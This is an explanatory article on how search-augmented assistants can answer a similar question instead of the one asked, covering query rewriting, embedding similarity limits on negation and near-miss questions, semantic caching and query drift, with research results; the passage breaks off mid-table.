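# Search-Augmented Assistants That Answer a Similar Question Instead of the One Asked

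## How an assistant comes to answer a different question

A search-augmented assistant is a language model that turns the user's question into one or more searches, reads some of the results, and writes an answer with links to its sources. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft Copilot work this way for at least some questions, as do many smaller assistants that organisations use to search their own documents.

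Searching gives the model facts that it did not learn in training, but it can also cause errors that have little to do with fabrication. The collection may have no page on exactly what the user asked but a very good page on a similar question. The assistant can then write a fluent, correctly cited answer to the similar question, and the user has no particular reason to suspect a switch.

In an invented example, a user asks a university's assistant, "Can visiting students borrow books in August?" The closest page on the library's website is headed "Can students borrow books in August?", and the answer under it is yes. Visiting students are not allowed to borrow books then, but the page does not mention them. The assistant replies "Yes" and links to the page.

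### The test for question substitution

The asked question is the user's question with all its conditions, and the answered question is the one the reply answers. Question substitution is the failure in which the two differ in a way that changes the correct answer and the assistant does not tell the user.

The test is to take the correct answer to the answered question and see whether it would be wrong or incomplete as an answer to the asked one. "Yes, students can borrow books in August" is true, and it is the wrong thing to tell a visiting student. (Researchers have a formal relative of this test, question entailment, which asks whether every answer to one question also answers another.)

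An assistant can reword a question without failing the test. A search for "August lending rules for visiting students" drops four of the question's seven words but loses nothing that matters. Nor does an assistant fail if it replies that the library lets students borrow in August but that it found nothing on visiting students, because the user then knows which question the page answers. The test depends on the facts as well as the words. At a library that treats all students alike, the same "Yes" from the same page would be correct, though only by luck. Judging whether swapping one question for another does harm therefore requires knowing the answers to both.

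### What it is not

The best-known failure of language models is invention, or hallucination. In the library case the assistant invents nothing. The cited page supports the claim, and engineers call that support grounding. (Google, in its guide for website owners, also uses the word for the whole technique of retrieving pages and writing an answer from them.)

A response can be grounded in its sources without answering the question, and at least one family of benchmarks scores the two separately. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) tests how faithfully models answer from a long document. A language model judges whether the document supports every informative claim in the response, and whether the response addresses the user's request. A response that doesn't address the request is disqualified, however well supported it is. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps this rule and counts such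 responses as inaccurate. The examples of disqualified responses include plain evasions, such as one that gave no substantive information on any of the main causes the user had asked about. A direct "Yes" to a similar question is probably harder to catch, because it looks responsive and the judging model has to detect one missing word.

An assistant can also answer the question asked but rely on a bad source, which is a different problem. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, answered the query "How many rocks should I eat?" from a piece of satire that a geological software company had republished. Google (2024) explained that this was one of the only websites that addressed the question. In the same post, Google said that its overviews usually go wrong for reasons such as "misinterpreting queries" rather than by inventing information, though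 it gave no counts.

Outdated pages are harder to classify. If the library's page on visiting students still presents last year's rule as current, an assistant that repeats the rule has answered the right question with outdated information. But if the page clearly labels the rule as applying to summer 2024 and the user asked about this summer, the assistant has substituted a question about a different year.

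The remaining related problem is open ambiguity. If a user at a university with two libraries asks "Can students borrow books in August?" without saying which library, an assistant that picks one is guessing, perhaps poorly. This differs from overriding a condition the user stated, such as the visiting student's.

### From the question to the answer

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a service that builds search assistants over a customer's documents. Its *How AI Search works* describes the stages. Before anyone asks a question, the service cuts each document into short passages, or chunks. It then computes an embedding for each chunk. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the text, built so that related texts have embeddings that are close together.

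Splitting documents into chunks can separate a rule from its exception before any search runs. Suppose the library did publish the exception, three paragraphs below the general rule. The two may land in different chunks, and the search may return only one of them. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports a real case in which two nearly identical queries got different answers. The guidance was in the collection both times, but the search returned a passage with the management protocol for one query and a bare definition from the same document for the other.

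Many systems use query rewriting, which turns the user's words into one or more search queries, by rule or with a language model. Vendors do this differently. Cloudflare's *Query rewriting* states that the service uses the first message in a conversation as it stands. Only follow-ups go to a language model for rewriting, together with the conversation so far, so that "How do I deploy one?" becomes "deploy Cloudflare Worker getting started". The library question would therefore reach the search intact as an opening message, but would be more likely to be changed as a follow-up. If the user began by asking about visiting students and then typed "Can they borrow books in August?", a model would have to work out who "they" are, and could easily produce "student library borrowing August". Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) acknowledges that context may not fully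 carry across several follow-ups, and that it may also carry into a question the user meant as a separate one.

Cloudflare lists removing "filler words or irrelevant details" as one purpose of rewriting. That is sensible for search, but a word like "visiting" can easily look irrelevant. Rewriting can also add details. An older version of Cloudflare's *Query rewriting* gives the example of a user who asks how to make something work when an API call (a request from one program to another) keeps failing. The rewritten query adds authentication headers, rate limiting and a "500 error", none of which the user mentioned.

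The large public assistants shorten questions more heavily. Microsoft tells users that Copilot searches with a few words from the prompt, and uses the full prompt only if it is very short. In one of Microsoft's examples for administrators, a user who is considering acquiring a company called Fabrikam asks for a summary of its finances and strategy. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", leaving out the acquisition. In OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher's question about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". ChatGPT may also use saved memories when it rewrites a question. If a saved memory records that the user is vegan, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan ones. This is often what the user wants, but it adds a condition that the user did not state in the request.

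Google instead splits the question into several searches, a technique it calls query fan-out. Reid (2025), writing as Google's head of Search in *AI in Search*, said the technique breaks a question into subtopics and searches them all at once, and that a research mode then in development could issue hundreds of searches. For the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google lists three possible searches, on the best herbicides, ways to get rid of weeds without chemicals, and how to keep weeds from appearing. None of these is the question asked, and the last suits a lawn that doesn't have weeds yet. Splitting may well protect against substitution. For the library question, one of the searches might be "visiting student library card", which might find the exception that a single search would miss. Substitution can still happen later, if the model builds its reply from whichever search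 returned the clearest page.

The system then runs the search. In vector search, it computes an embedding for the query and looks for chunks whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction, usually measured by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. Keyword search looks for the query's actual words. Cloudflare's *AI Search now has hybrid search and relevance boosting* (2026) describes a service that runs both and merges the results, since vector search can find a passage that shares the query's meaning but not its words. Both methods can return the library page, because its heading contains six of the seven words in the user's question and its subject is the same. Similarity scores are a poor measure of how the seventh word changes the question.

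Some systems add a reranker, a second, slower model that processes the query and each passage together and reorders the first results. This gives it a better chance of detecting that nothing in a passage corresponds to "visiting". Cloudflare leaves this stage off by default. A reranker only sorts what the search has already found, so if every passage is about students in general, one of them will still rank first.

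When the model then writes its answer, it normally still has the original question, even if the search query was a poor copy of it. Google's documentation for app developers describes the model as formulating a response to "the original prompt". Losing a word in the search query is therefore not enough to cause the failure. The model must also overlook the difference between a page about students and a question about visiting students. Models do sometimes lose conditions at this point. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) reports on an assistant for drone rules that often left out conditions, exceptions or numerical thresholds, which may be all a drone operator needs to know, when the search returned weak or scattered passages. Its responses in those cases tended to be plausible but incomplete.

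The model may also search again. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and comparative research can take ten or more. Each new query depends on what the last one found, so the model can either correct an early mistake or carry it into every later search.

Finally, the assistant attaches citations. Anthropic's include up to 150 characters of the cited text, enough to quote "Students may borrow books in August", which most readers would take as confirmation. A citation can show that the page supports the claim, but it is much less useful for showing that the page never mentions visiting students. The search queries are a better clue when users can see them. Copilot shows the exact query it sent when users click "Sources", and Google returns the queries to developers who build on its Gemini models. Comparing the queries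 with the question will reveal a word the assistant dropped when rewriting the question, but not one it lost while reading.

A system with a semantic cache can skip nearly all of these stages. The cache stores past questions with their answers and reuses an answer when a new question is similar enough. If another student had asked the general question the day before, the visiting student could get the stored "Yes" without a new search. Cloudflare's *Similarity cache* describes a version that compares short overlapping runs of words. The two library questions share four of their seven distinct two-word runs. Cloudflare gives "What's the weather like today?" and "How's the weather today?" as an example of a match at its default setting, and those questions share one of six. API7's *Semantic Caching*, the documentation for another product, warns that "two requests with different meanings can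 still clear the threshold".

### Differences that change the answer

A dropped qualifier, as in the library example, is one of several small differences that can turn one question into another. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) produced the best inventory of what a search system retrieves while creating training data for *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*. They wanted near-miss questions, which resemble an original in wording or aim but have a different correct answer. They took questions from a standard research collection, ran them through a system that searches Wikipedia and extracts answers, and kept the passages that yielded a wrong answer. A second model then wrote the question that each passage does answer.

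That last step means working out from a wrong answer which question the system answered. When asked for the captain of Richmond Football Club, the system correctly returned Trent Cotchin. It also returned Jeff Hogg, who would be correct if the question were about 1994, and Steve Morris, who would be correct if it were about the reserve team.

| Difference | Asked question | Answered question | Origin of the pair |
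|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who is the captain of Richmond Football Club? | Who is the captain of Richmond's reserve team? | Paranjape and colleagues |
| Date | Who is the captain of Richmond Football Club? | Who captained the team in 1994? | Paranjape and colleagues |
| Negation | What religion does not keep the sabbath day? | What religion observes the sabbath day? | Paranjape and colleagues |
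| Dropped qualifier | When does the second half of season 8 of *The Walking Dead* start? | When does season 8 start? | Paranjape and colleagues |
| Reversed roles | Which flights go from New York to Florida? | Which flights go from Florida to New York? | Adapted from *PAWS* |
| Type of question | May students keep a library book past its due date? | What is the fine for keeping a library book past its due date? | Invented |

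In the data that Paranjape and colleagues generated, half of the changes were to the person or thing the question referred to. Another 30% were to what the question asked about it, as when "who won the war" becomes "who started the war". Adding, removing or sharpening a detail made up 13%, and negations 1%. When the team checked 100 of the generated examples by hand, about a quarter were still faulty after filtering. The percentages also describe only one system searching one encyclopaedia for short factual answers. They give an idea of which near-misses a search turns up, but not how often an assistant would mistake one for the question asked.

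Negation and word order are rare in that sample, but researchers have built tests around both because changing a few words is enough to change the meaning. The flights pair is from *PAWS* (2019), a collection of 108,463 sentence pairs that share many words, only some of which are paraphrases. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) used the term "structural near-misses" for pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning because of a negation, a change of order or a flipped spatial relation.

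The last row of the table concerns permission and consequence. A page that lists a daily fine shows what a student pays for lateness, but it may not settle whether lateness is allowed. An assistant that takes the fine to mean "you can keep it, for a fee" has found the consequence and presented it as permission.

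## Why similarity scores miss differences that change the answer

Most of the pairs in the table above share nearly all their words, so they predictably get high similarity scores. It is less clear whether better training could separate them or whether the problem comes from representing each text as a single list of numbers. A mathematical argument supports the second explanation, but the experiments are more convincing.

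### The acceptance rule

A semantic cache, or any other component that has to decide whether two texts amount to the same thing, usually applies a single rule. It accepts the candidate c for the question q if

cos(e(q), e(c)) ≥ τ

where e(q) and e(c) are the two embeddings and τ is a threshold that someone chose in advance, such as 0.8. To compute the cosine, the system multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares). A search system normally has no threshold and just takes the highest-scoring passages, but it ranks them by the same number.

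The library example shows how the rule fails with the simplest kind of embedding, one that only records which words occur. To keep the arithmetic short, we can reduce the visiting student's question to four equally weighted words: "visiting", "students", "borrow" and "August". The heading on the library's page has the same words without "visiting". The two share three words, and their vectors have lengths √4 and √3, so their cosine is 3/(2√3), or about 0.87.

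A true paraphrase, "Do guest undergraduates get loans in August?", reduces to "guest", "undergraduates", "loans" and "August". It shares only one of these four words with the original, so the cosine is 1/(2 × 2), or 0.25. A system with a threshold of 0.8 therefore accepts the near-miss and rejects the paraphrase. Any threshold low enough to let the paraphrase through also lets the near-miss through.

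### What training repairs

Trained embedding models handle the paraphrase well. Training adjusts a model until pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, score higher than mismatched ones. "Guest undergraduates" and "visiting students" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are close.

*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten large language models. The best embedding model scored 88.8 out of 100 at rating how similar two sentences are, and the best language model scored 88.5. The best scores on a group of tasks that includes spotting duplicate questions and paraphrases were 87.1 for embedding models and 86.3 for language models. A model with a high average score can still fail on pairs where one word decides the answer.

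Training helps less with near-misses. The mismatched passages used in training are mostly about other subjects, so a model can reject them by subject alone, without learning what "visiting" changes. Negation is harder still. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, point out that the usual training objective pushes apart texts with different content, but a statement and its negation have almost the same content. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96. With one of the sentences negated, the cosine was 0.98.

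Such examples don't show that embeddings contain nothing about negation. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but change most of the words when they restate it, so comparing natural reversals with natural restatements mixes up meaning and wording. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated the two by writing four variants of each of 20 statements. Two variants kept the meaning and two reversed it, with one of each pair worded closely to the original and the other distantly.

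Reversals worded like the original almost always scored as more similar to it than restatements in very different words. When the amount of shared wording was equal, the nine encoder set-ups ranged from roughly chance to fairly good, and the best two ranked a paraphrase above a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The scores from those two did reflect the reversal, but in ordinary text wording had a much larger effect. The best threshold also shifted by a median of 0.26 between close and distant wording, which is a serious problem for a rule with only one threshold.

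Frias also audited a working system that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The system approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, above the cut-off of 0.60. The study used one annotator and only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording in each of its two tasks, so the percentages are rough, but the direction of the wording effect is much less in doubt.

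### The superposition argument

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, by Radoslav Ralev and four colleagues at the database company Redis, argues that the weakness is built into single-vector embeddings. It starts from the premise that, to be useful for search, these embeddings should place a text about two things close to texts about either one and far from everything else.

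Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, had worked out where such a text would have to go. Their subject was CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in one shared space. For a picture of a car and a ball, they looked for the direction that is as similar as possible to "car" and "ball" and as dissimilar as possible to every other concept. If the concepts point in all directions, their sum roughly cancels out, and the best direction is that of the two vectors added together:

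e(car, ball) ≈ (e(car) + e(ball)) / ‖e(car) + e(ball)‖

The denominator only scales the result back to length 1. Physicists call a sum like this a superposition.

Addition ignores order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same parts, so their totals are the same. The same is true of flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. Addition also loses binding, meaning which description belongs to which thing. Suppose the embedding of a red car is mostly "car" with a little "red" mixed in, and the embedding of a black ball is mostly "ball" with a little "black". Then a red car beside a black ball and a black car beside a red ball both add up to car plus ball plus a little red plus a little black.

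Similarity scores fail on negation for a different reason. Kang and colleagues require a statement and its negation to be less similar than any other pair. In their idealised space, the vector for "not a car" must therefore point exactly opposite to the vector for "car", and likewise for "not a ball" and "ball". This puts "not a car" and "not a ball" as far apart as "car" and "ball". The negated phrases should be closer together, because both describe almost everything.

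Ralev and colleagues carry the argument over to text under three assumptions:

- Each text has one embedding of length 1.
- The decision depends only on the cosine of two embeddings.
- The scoring step cannot compare individual words.

They conclude that any encoder that keeps a composition near its parts must have some near-misses that no fixed margin separates from true paraphrases. Any threshold will therefore wrongly accept or wrongly reject some pair.

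The paper calls the theorem informal, omits the full formal version for text, and refers readers to Kang and colleagues for the proofs. Those proofs cover images and captions in a simplified setting, where concepts are mutually exclusive and there are no more concepts than dimensions in the embedding space.

The original proof also has a gap. It starts by requiring only that a picture of a car and a ball be closer to "car" than to unrelated concepts, but then replaces this with a stronger requirement, that the picture be in the best possible position. The exact sum follows from that stronger requirement. A vector slightly off the sum would still meet the starting requirement, and the small difference could record the order. The requirement on negation is also doubtful for search, because someone who asks which religions do not keep the sabbath would find a page about keeping it more useful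 than a page about cars.

The superposition argument makes it plausible that embeddings encode little about order, binding and negation, but it does not show that they encode nothing about them. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the effect of negation in a model that, like CLIP, embeds images and text together. Adding "not" to a phrase shifted its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The embedding did encode the negation, and the paper attributes the failure to how the score uses it. The superposition argument also does not show how often real questions involve pairs that the threshold gets wrong.

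### Training on near-misses

If an embedding has limited capacity, training an encoder to separate near-misses should make it worse at other searches. Ralev and colleagues tested this prediction on four encoders. They trained one version of each on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, a collection of real search questions, each with a matching passage and a mismatched one. They trained a second version on a mixture in which 19% of the examples were the structural near-misses mentioned earlier. They then tested both versions on standard search benchmarks that neither had trained on.

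The main measure was nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). It adds up credit for each relevant result, with less credit for results further down the list, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ordering. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.29 when it comes tenth.

Near-miss training lowered the mean score of three encoders by 8% to 9%. The fourth encoder had been the best, but its score fell by 40%, from 0.543 to 0.324, making it the worst. The training helped most with negated and spatially reversed sentences, whose similarity scores dropped clearly. Scores for sentences with swapped roles or descriptions still overlapped heavily with the rest.

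These results fit the prediction, but they don't prove that geometry is the cause. In the near-miss examples, the matching text was the original sentence itself, so the encoder learned to penalise small edits without being trained to keep reworded sentences close. A different training method might have caused a smaller drop. The geometric argument also doesn't explain why one encoder's drop was more than four times as large as the others'.

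Other groups have found similar losses. Petcu and colleagues trained a single-vector model on a set of negation examples for twenty rounds. Its accuracy on negation rose from 12% after the first round to 52%, but its score on an ordinary search benchmark fell from 0.35 to 0.06. A model that keeps a separate vector for each word improved from 21% to 45% on negation, and its search score fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. We would expect this difference if the single vector were the limiting factor.

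van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, complicate the picture. They found that choosing a better moment to stop training rescued much of the loss. A single-vector model scored 0.06 on ordinary search when they picked the version that was best at negation, and 0.20 when they picked the best compromise, at a cost of about one percentage point on negation. A reranker that reads question and passage together showed the same pattern, with 0.16 and 0.30. The superposition argument does not apply to that reranker at all, so at least part of the damage is ordinary overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a narrow set of examples.

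Training an encoder to match fine details other than negation can also make it worse at other searches. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested searches over Chinese image captions, where a query for "purple flower" could bring up purple butterflies. Training a small encoder on keywords raised its score on the captions from 78.9 to 87.2, but lowered its score by about four points on product search and six on video search. A search for the second season of the television series *Alone* in Chinese could then give too much weight to "season 2" or "Chinese" and too little to the name of the series. The paper calls this trade-off the granularity dilemma.

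### Comparing the texts word by word

Ralev and colleagues propose dropping the third assumption. Cosine similarity still fetches the first 100 candidates. A second component, the verifier, then compares the question with each candidate using a grid of cosine similarities between every token in the question and every token in the candidate (a token is a word or part of one). The idea comes from Kang and colleagues, who compared caption words with image patches in the same way.

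Late interaction, or MaxSim, was the simplest verifier that worked well as a reranker. For each token of the question, it finds the best match anywhere in the candidate, then averages the scores of those matches. With the encoder fixed, MaxSim improved ordinary search rankings more than any other verifier, but it scored near-misses almost as high as exact matches.

Every word of "flights from New York to Florida" also appears in "flights from Florida to New York", so the formula scores them as an almost perfect match. The match isn't exact because the surrounding words shift each token's embedding a little. MaxSim also works in only one direction, from the question to the candidate. If a student asks the general library question and the candidate is about visiting students, every word of the question has a match, and the extra word in the candidate doesn't lower the score.

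A verifier that learns patterns in the grid can account for where the matches fall. The team trained a very small Transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, to do this. It gave near-misses much lower scores than MaxSim did, and it worked best when the team trained the encoder along with it. Ranking relevant texts highly and rejecting texts with a different meaning are separate tasks, and a good score on the first is no evidence of a good score on the second.

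It is unclear how well the trained verifier would work in actual use. The team generated the near-misses automatically, and its 5,964 test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. The team also reported only average scores on near-misses, so the results do not show how many true paraphrases the verifier would reject at a given threshold. Redis sells caching software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem and the remedy.

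### Whether larger models do better

The encoders in the Redis study were small, and larger ones might reasonably be expected to do better. Results on negation go back to *NevIR* (2023), which tests models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair comes with two questions, one for each document, and a model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random guessing passes 25% of the time. A model that ranks the same document first for both questions always fails, so a model can score below chance. No single-vector model in the original study scored above 12%.

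van den Elsen and colleagues reran the test in 2025 with newer models. These are some of their results:

| How the model compares texts | Model | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| One vector per text | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| One vector per token (late interaction) | ColBERTv1 | 19.8% |
| Reads question and document together | jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | 65.2% |
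| Language model that reorders the documents | o3-mini | 77.3% |

Reading the two texts together seems to explain the differences better than model size does. Other single-vector models about as large as GritLM, with seven or eight billion parameters, scored between 13% and 20%, while the Jina reranker, which reads them together, has only 278 million.

Newer embedding models still have the problem. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse only one claim in a document, for example by changing a blood count that "will return to normal" into one that "often remains elevated". Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original above the altered version 58% of the time, compared with 56% for a current Jina model and 84% for BM25, a standard keyword search formula. The search topics did not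 call for either version over the other, so these figures measure sensitivity to the change, not correct answers. BM25 cannot interpret negation either, but its scores do respond to changes in wording.

In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) tested retrieval on computer code because they could run each candidate to check whether it was right. They described 939 small programming tasks in words and, for each task, put one working solution into the collection along with up to four copies, each broken by a single edit. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, the best model they tried, always had a working solution among its first ten results but ranked one first only 33% of the time. In 67% of the tasks, it scored at least one broken copy above the working solution. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 78%, barely better than the 80% expected from ordering all five candidates at random. These percentages apply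 only when a near-identical wrong candidate is present, and Kapoor and Khan do not estimate how often that happens in practice.

Conditions cause trouble even without negation. Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* by searching descriptions of 50,000 invented people, each with a list of things they like. For questions about a single item, Qwen3-Embedding-8B found only 5% of the right people in its first 100 results, compared with 96% for BM25 and 93% for a late-interaction model. The embedding model failed before any conditions were combined, so the cause is probably that one vector cannot hold a long list of unrelated facts. On questions about Wikipedia topics, where meaning helps more, the same model found 38% of the right pages and BM25 only 20%. Replacing embeddings with keyword search would therefore improve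 results for some questions but worsen them for others.

*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the library case. The researchers built groups of nearly identical tables in which only one table could answer a given question. In their example, a question asks which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table for that quarter has a similarity score of 0.88, while a table covering other periods scores 0.89. The best embedding model ranked a table from the right group first for 67% of questions, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18%. Within the right group, it did about as well as picking at random. The largest Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, did only modestly better at this than the smallest, with 0.6 billion.

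The team repeated the test with 217 tables that it had not altered to create near-misses, such as tables already divided by period. A Jina embedding model ranked a table from the right group first for 95% of the 77 questions, but it ranked the table that could answer the question first for 14%.

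## Experiments on query rewriting and query drift

Similarity scores compare passages with a query, which is often not what the user typed. Query drift occurs when a system expands or rewrites the query and moves it away from what the user wants to know. Researchers were studying this problem long before language models took over the job of changing queries.

### How expansion makes a query drift

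Early systems expanded queries instead of rephrasing them. They ran the user's query once, treated the top few documents as relevant, and added words from those documents to the query before searching again. This is called pseudo-relevance feedback ("pseudo" because nobody checks whether the documents are relevant). It helps when users and documents use different words for the same thing. But if the top documents are about something slightly different, the added words steer the second search toward that subject.

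Later researchers cite *Improving Automatic Query Expansion* (Mitra, Singhal and Buckley, 1998) for the term "query drift". The paper's remedy was to choose the feedback documents more carefully before taking words from them.

A formula that J. J. Rocchio published in 1971 shows how drift happens. In its simplest form, it adds the average of the top k documents to the query:

q′ = q + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

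Here q is the vector of the original query, d₁ to dₖ are the vectors of the documents, and q′ is the expanded query. The visiting student's question, reduced as before to "visiting", "students", "borrow" and "August", is (1, 1, 1, 1). If the top passages are all about students in general, their average is (0, 1, 1, 1), and the expanded query is

(1, 1, 1, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 2, 2)

"Visiting" is still in the query, but it now counts half as much as each of the other words. The cosine between the query and the general page rises from 0.87 to 6/(√13 × √3), or 0.96.

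Suppose the library also has a page headed "Visiting students in August". It shares three of the question's four words, so it starts with the same score as the general page, 0.87. If several general pages keep it out of the first results, expansion lowers its score to 5/(√13 × √3), or 0.80, and the general page, which is the wrong one, ranks above it.

Expansion improves results on average, but *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion* (2008) reports that for many searches it does worse than the original query, and therefore merges the results of both. *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of combining a query with feedback, two of which still average vectors much as Rocchio did. *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026) returns to the 1998 remedy with a better filter. A language model judges each document, and only those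 it considers relevant contribute words. The paper argues for this over having the model write the new words, because a model that lacks the collection's vocabulary can make drift worse.

### Telling a bad rewrite from a bad answer

An assistant has to rewrite a follow-up such as "When was it discovered?" into something like "When was DNA discovered?" before it can search. If the final answer is wrong, the error may have come from the rewriting or from a later step.

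In *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?*, Vakulenko, Longpre and colleagues (2020) put each question through the same system in three wordings: the user's original, a rewrite by a small language model, and a rewrite by a person. They attributed an error to the answering system if the person's wording failed, and to the rewriter if the person's wording worked but the model's did not.

They did this for two tasks. In the retrieval task, the system had to rank a relevant passage first out of about 38 million. In the reading task, a model already had the right passage and had to pick out the exact answer.

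| Outcome | Retrieval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 173 | 5,571 |
| Human wording failed | 51 (29%) | 3,042 (55%) |
| Human wording worked, machine wording failed | 19 (11%) | 272 (5%) |
| Both wordings worked | 103 (60%) | 2,257 (41%) |

The rewriter appears to cause only a small share of the errors, especially in reading, but the reading model often didn't need the rewrite. Of the 2,196 questions the model answered exactly right after a person reworded them, it also answered 77% exactly right from the user's original, incomplete wording. The equivalent figure for retrieval was 21%.

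Some of those answers may be fair, since a passage about DNA makes it fairly obvious what "it" refers to. Vakulenko and colleagues suspect that the model also used shortcuts, such as learning where in an article the answer tends to be. A model that relies on such a shortcut will give much the same answer whatever the question, so a bad rewrite does no visible harm. The low 5% figure is therefore weak evidence that the rewrites were good. For 341 questions, the model found the exact answer from the incomplete or machine wording but missed it when given the complete human wording.

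A reading model this insensitive to the question could easily answer a visiting student's question with a rule about students in general. The problem is hard to detect on benchmarks where nearly every passage answers the question it is paired with.

Retrieval results could change a lot even when a rewrite kept the question's meaning. When "they" was replaced with "the Hamilton Electors" in one question, only a third of the first thousand results stayed the same. A rewriter that couldn't produce apostrophes caused wrong answers by writing "Netflixs" for "Netflix's".

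Sometimes a rewrite lost a condition without affecting the result. "What are some ways to avoid injury?" retrieved a correct passage even though the user meant sports injuries, because of what the collection happened to contain. In a conversation about sociology, "What is the functionalist theory?" worked without the words "in sociology", but leaving the same detail out of another question in that conversation retrieved an irrelevant passage. Nobody could have told from the rewrites alone which omission would be harmful.

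The percentages are out of date because the reading model, built on BERT, could only mark a stretch of text as the answer, while today's assistants write their own. Comparing wordings is still useful, but it treats the human rewrite as correct by definition.

### Machine rewrites that beat human ones

Human annotators can also misread a conversation. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user wrote "their" to mean alpacas. The annotator took it to mean camelids, the wider family that includes camels, and so wrote a question that was similar to the user's but not the same.

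They compared rewrites of follow-up questions by how well each one worked as a search. Their measure, MRR@5 (mean reciprocal rank), gives a query 1 if the first relevant result comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/5, with nothing for a later result. The average over all queries, multiplied by 100, was:

| Version of the query | MRR@5 |
|---|---|
| User's own words | 9.24 |
| Rewritten by a person | 37.70 |
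| Rewritten by GPT-4o from the conversation | 43.41 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o from the conversation, the relevant document and the answer | 61.31 |

The last row is an unfair comparison, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. About 10% of the new names and other entities in those rewrites came from the document or the answer, compared with about 6% in the human rewrites. The third row is fairer because GPT-4o had only the information an annotator would have, and it still scored almost six points higher.

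GPT-4o's fair rewrites worked better for search than the human rewrites, but they did not lead to better answers. When a model received the correct document with each rewrite, its answers overlapped slightly less with the reference answers for GPT-4o's rewrites (32.3 on a measure of shared words) than for the human ones (33.0). This may be because GPT-4o's queries were good for finding the document but stated the user's question less exactly. The difference is small, and the answers may only have been worded differently.

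The stronger result came from a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's best rewrites. In use, the model received only the conversation, so it could not copy from the answer. In a complete system that retrieved its own documents, the shared-word score was 29.6 with the model's rewrites and 25.0 with human rewrites. This is good evidence that machine rewriting can improve final answers as well as searches, at least for follow-up questions.

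The paper provides weaker evidence about intent. The team found an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 between the rewrites and the original queries, and concluded that rewriting had preserved what users meant. But the human rewrites, which the team criticized for misreading users, scored almost the same as GPT-4o's. Frias's audit showed that even a rewrite that reverses an instruction can get a very high score.

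Vakulenko and colleagues found that neither word overlap nor embedding similarity between a machine rewrite and a human one reliably predicted whether the answer would be right. Word overlap gives every content word equal weight, so dropping a word that matters, such as "visiting", lowers the score no more than dropping one that doesn't affect the meaning.

### Rewriting questions that were already complete

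Rewriting has the most room to improve follow-up questions because their original wording is so poor, scoring only 9.24. It can do more harm to a complete question, whose original wording is already better.

Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, tested this with a small language model, Ministral 8B. Kotte instructed the model to write a better search query, "preserving the original intent while improving clarity and adding relevant context", and used nDCG@10, the ranking score introduced in the previous section, to measure search quality before and after the rewrite.

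Rewriting worsened the results for 225 of 648 questions about personal finance and investing (34.7%), improved them for 122 (18.8%), and made no noticeable difference for 301. The average score fell from 0.500 to 0.448. Rewriting with GPT-4o-mini also lowered it, to 0.461. On TREC-COVID, a collection of pandemic research with 50 test queries, rewriting instead improved the results for 30 queries and worsened them for 16. The average gain is uncertain with so few queries, but some of it came from the rewriter replacing unusual names for the virus, such as "2019-nCOV", with "COVID-19", the name that most of the papers used.

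Kotte examined the 20 finance queries whose results worsened most and found four kinds of failure. The last column below is a judgement about meaning, which the ranking score does not measure.

| Original query | Score | Rewritten query | Score | Did the question change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA? | 1.00 | How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA? | 0.00 | Yes, from whether to how |
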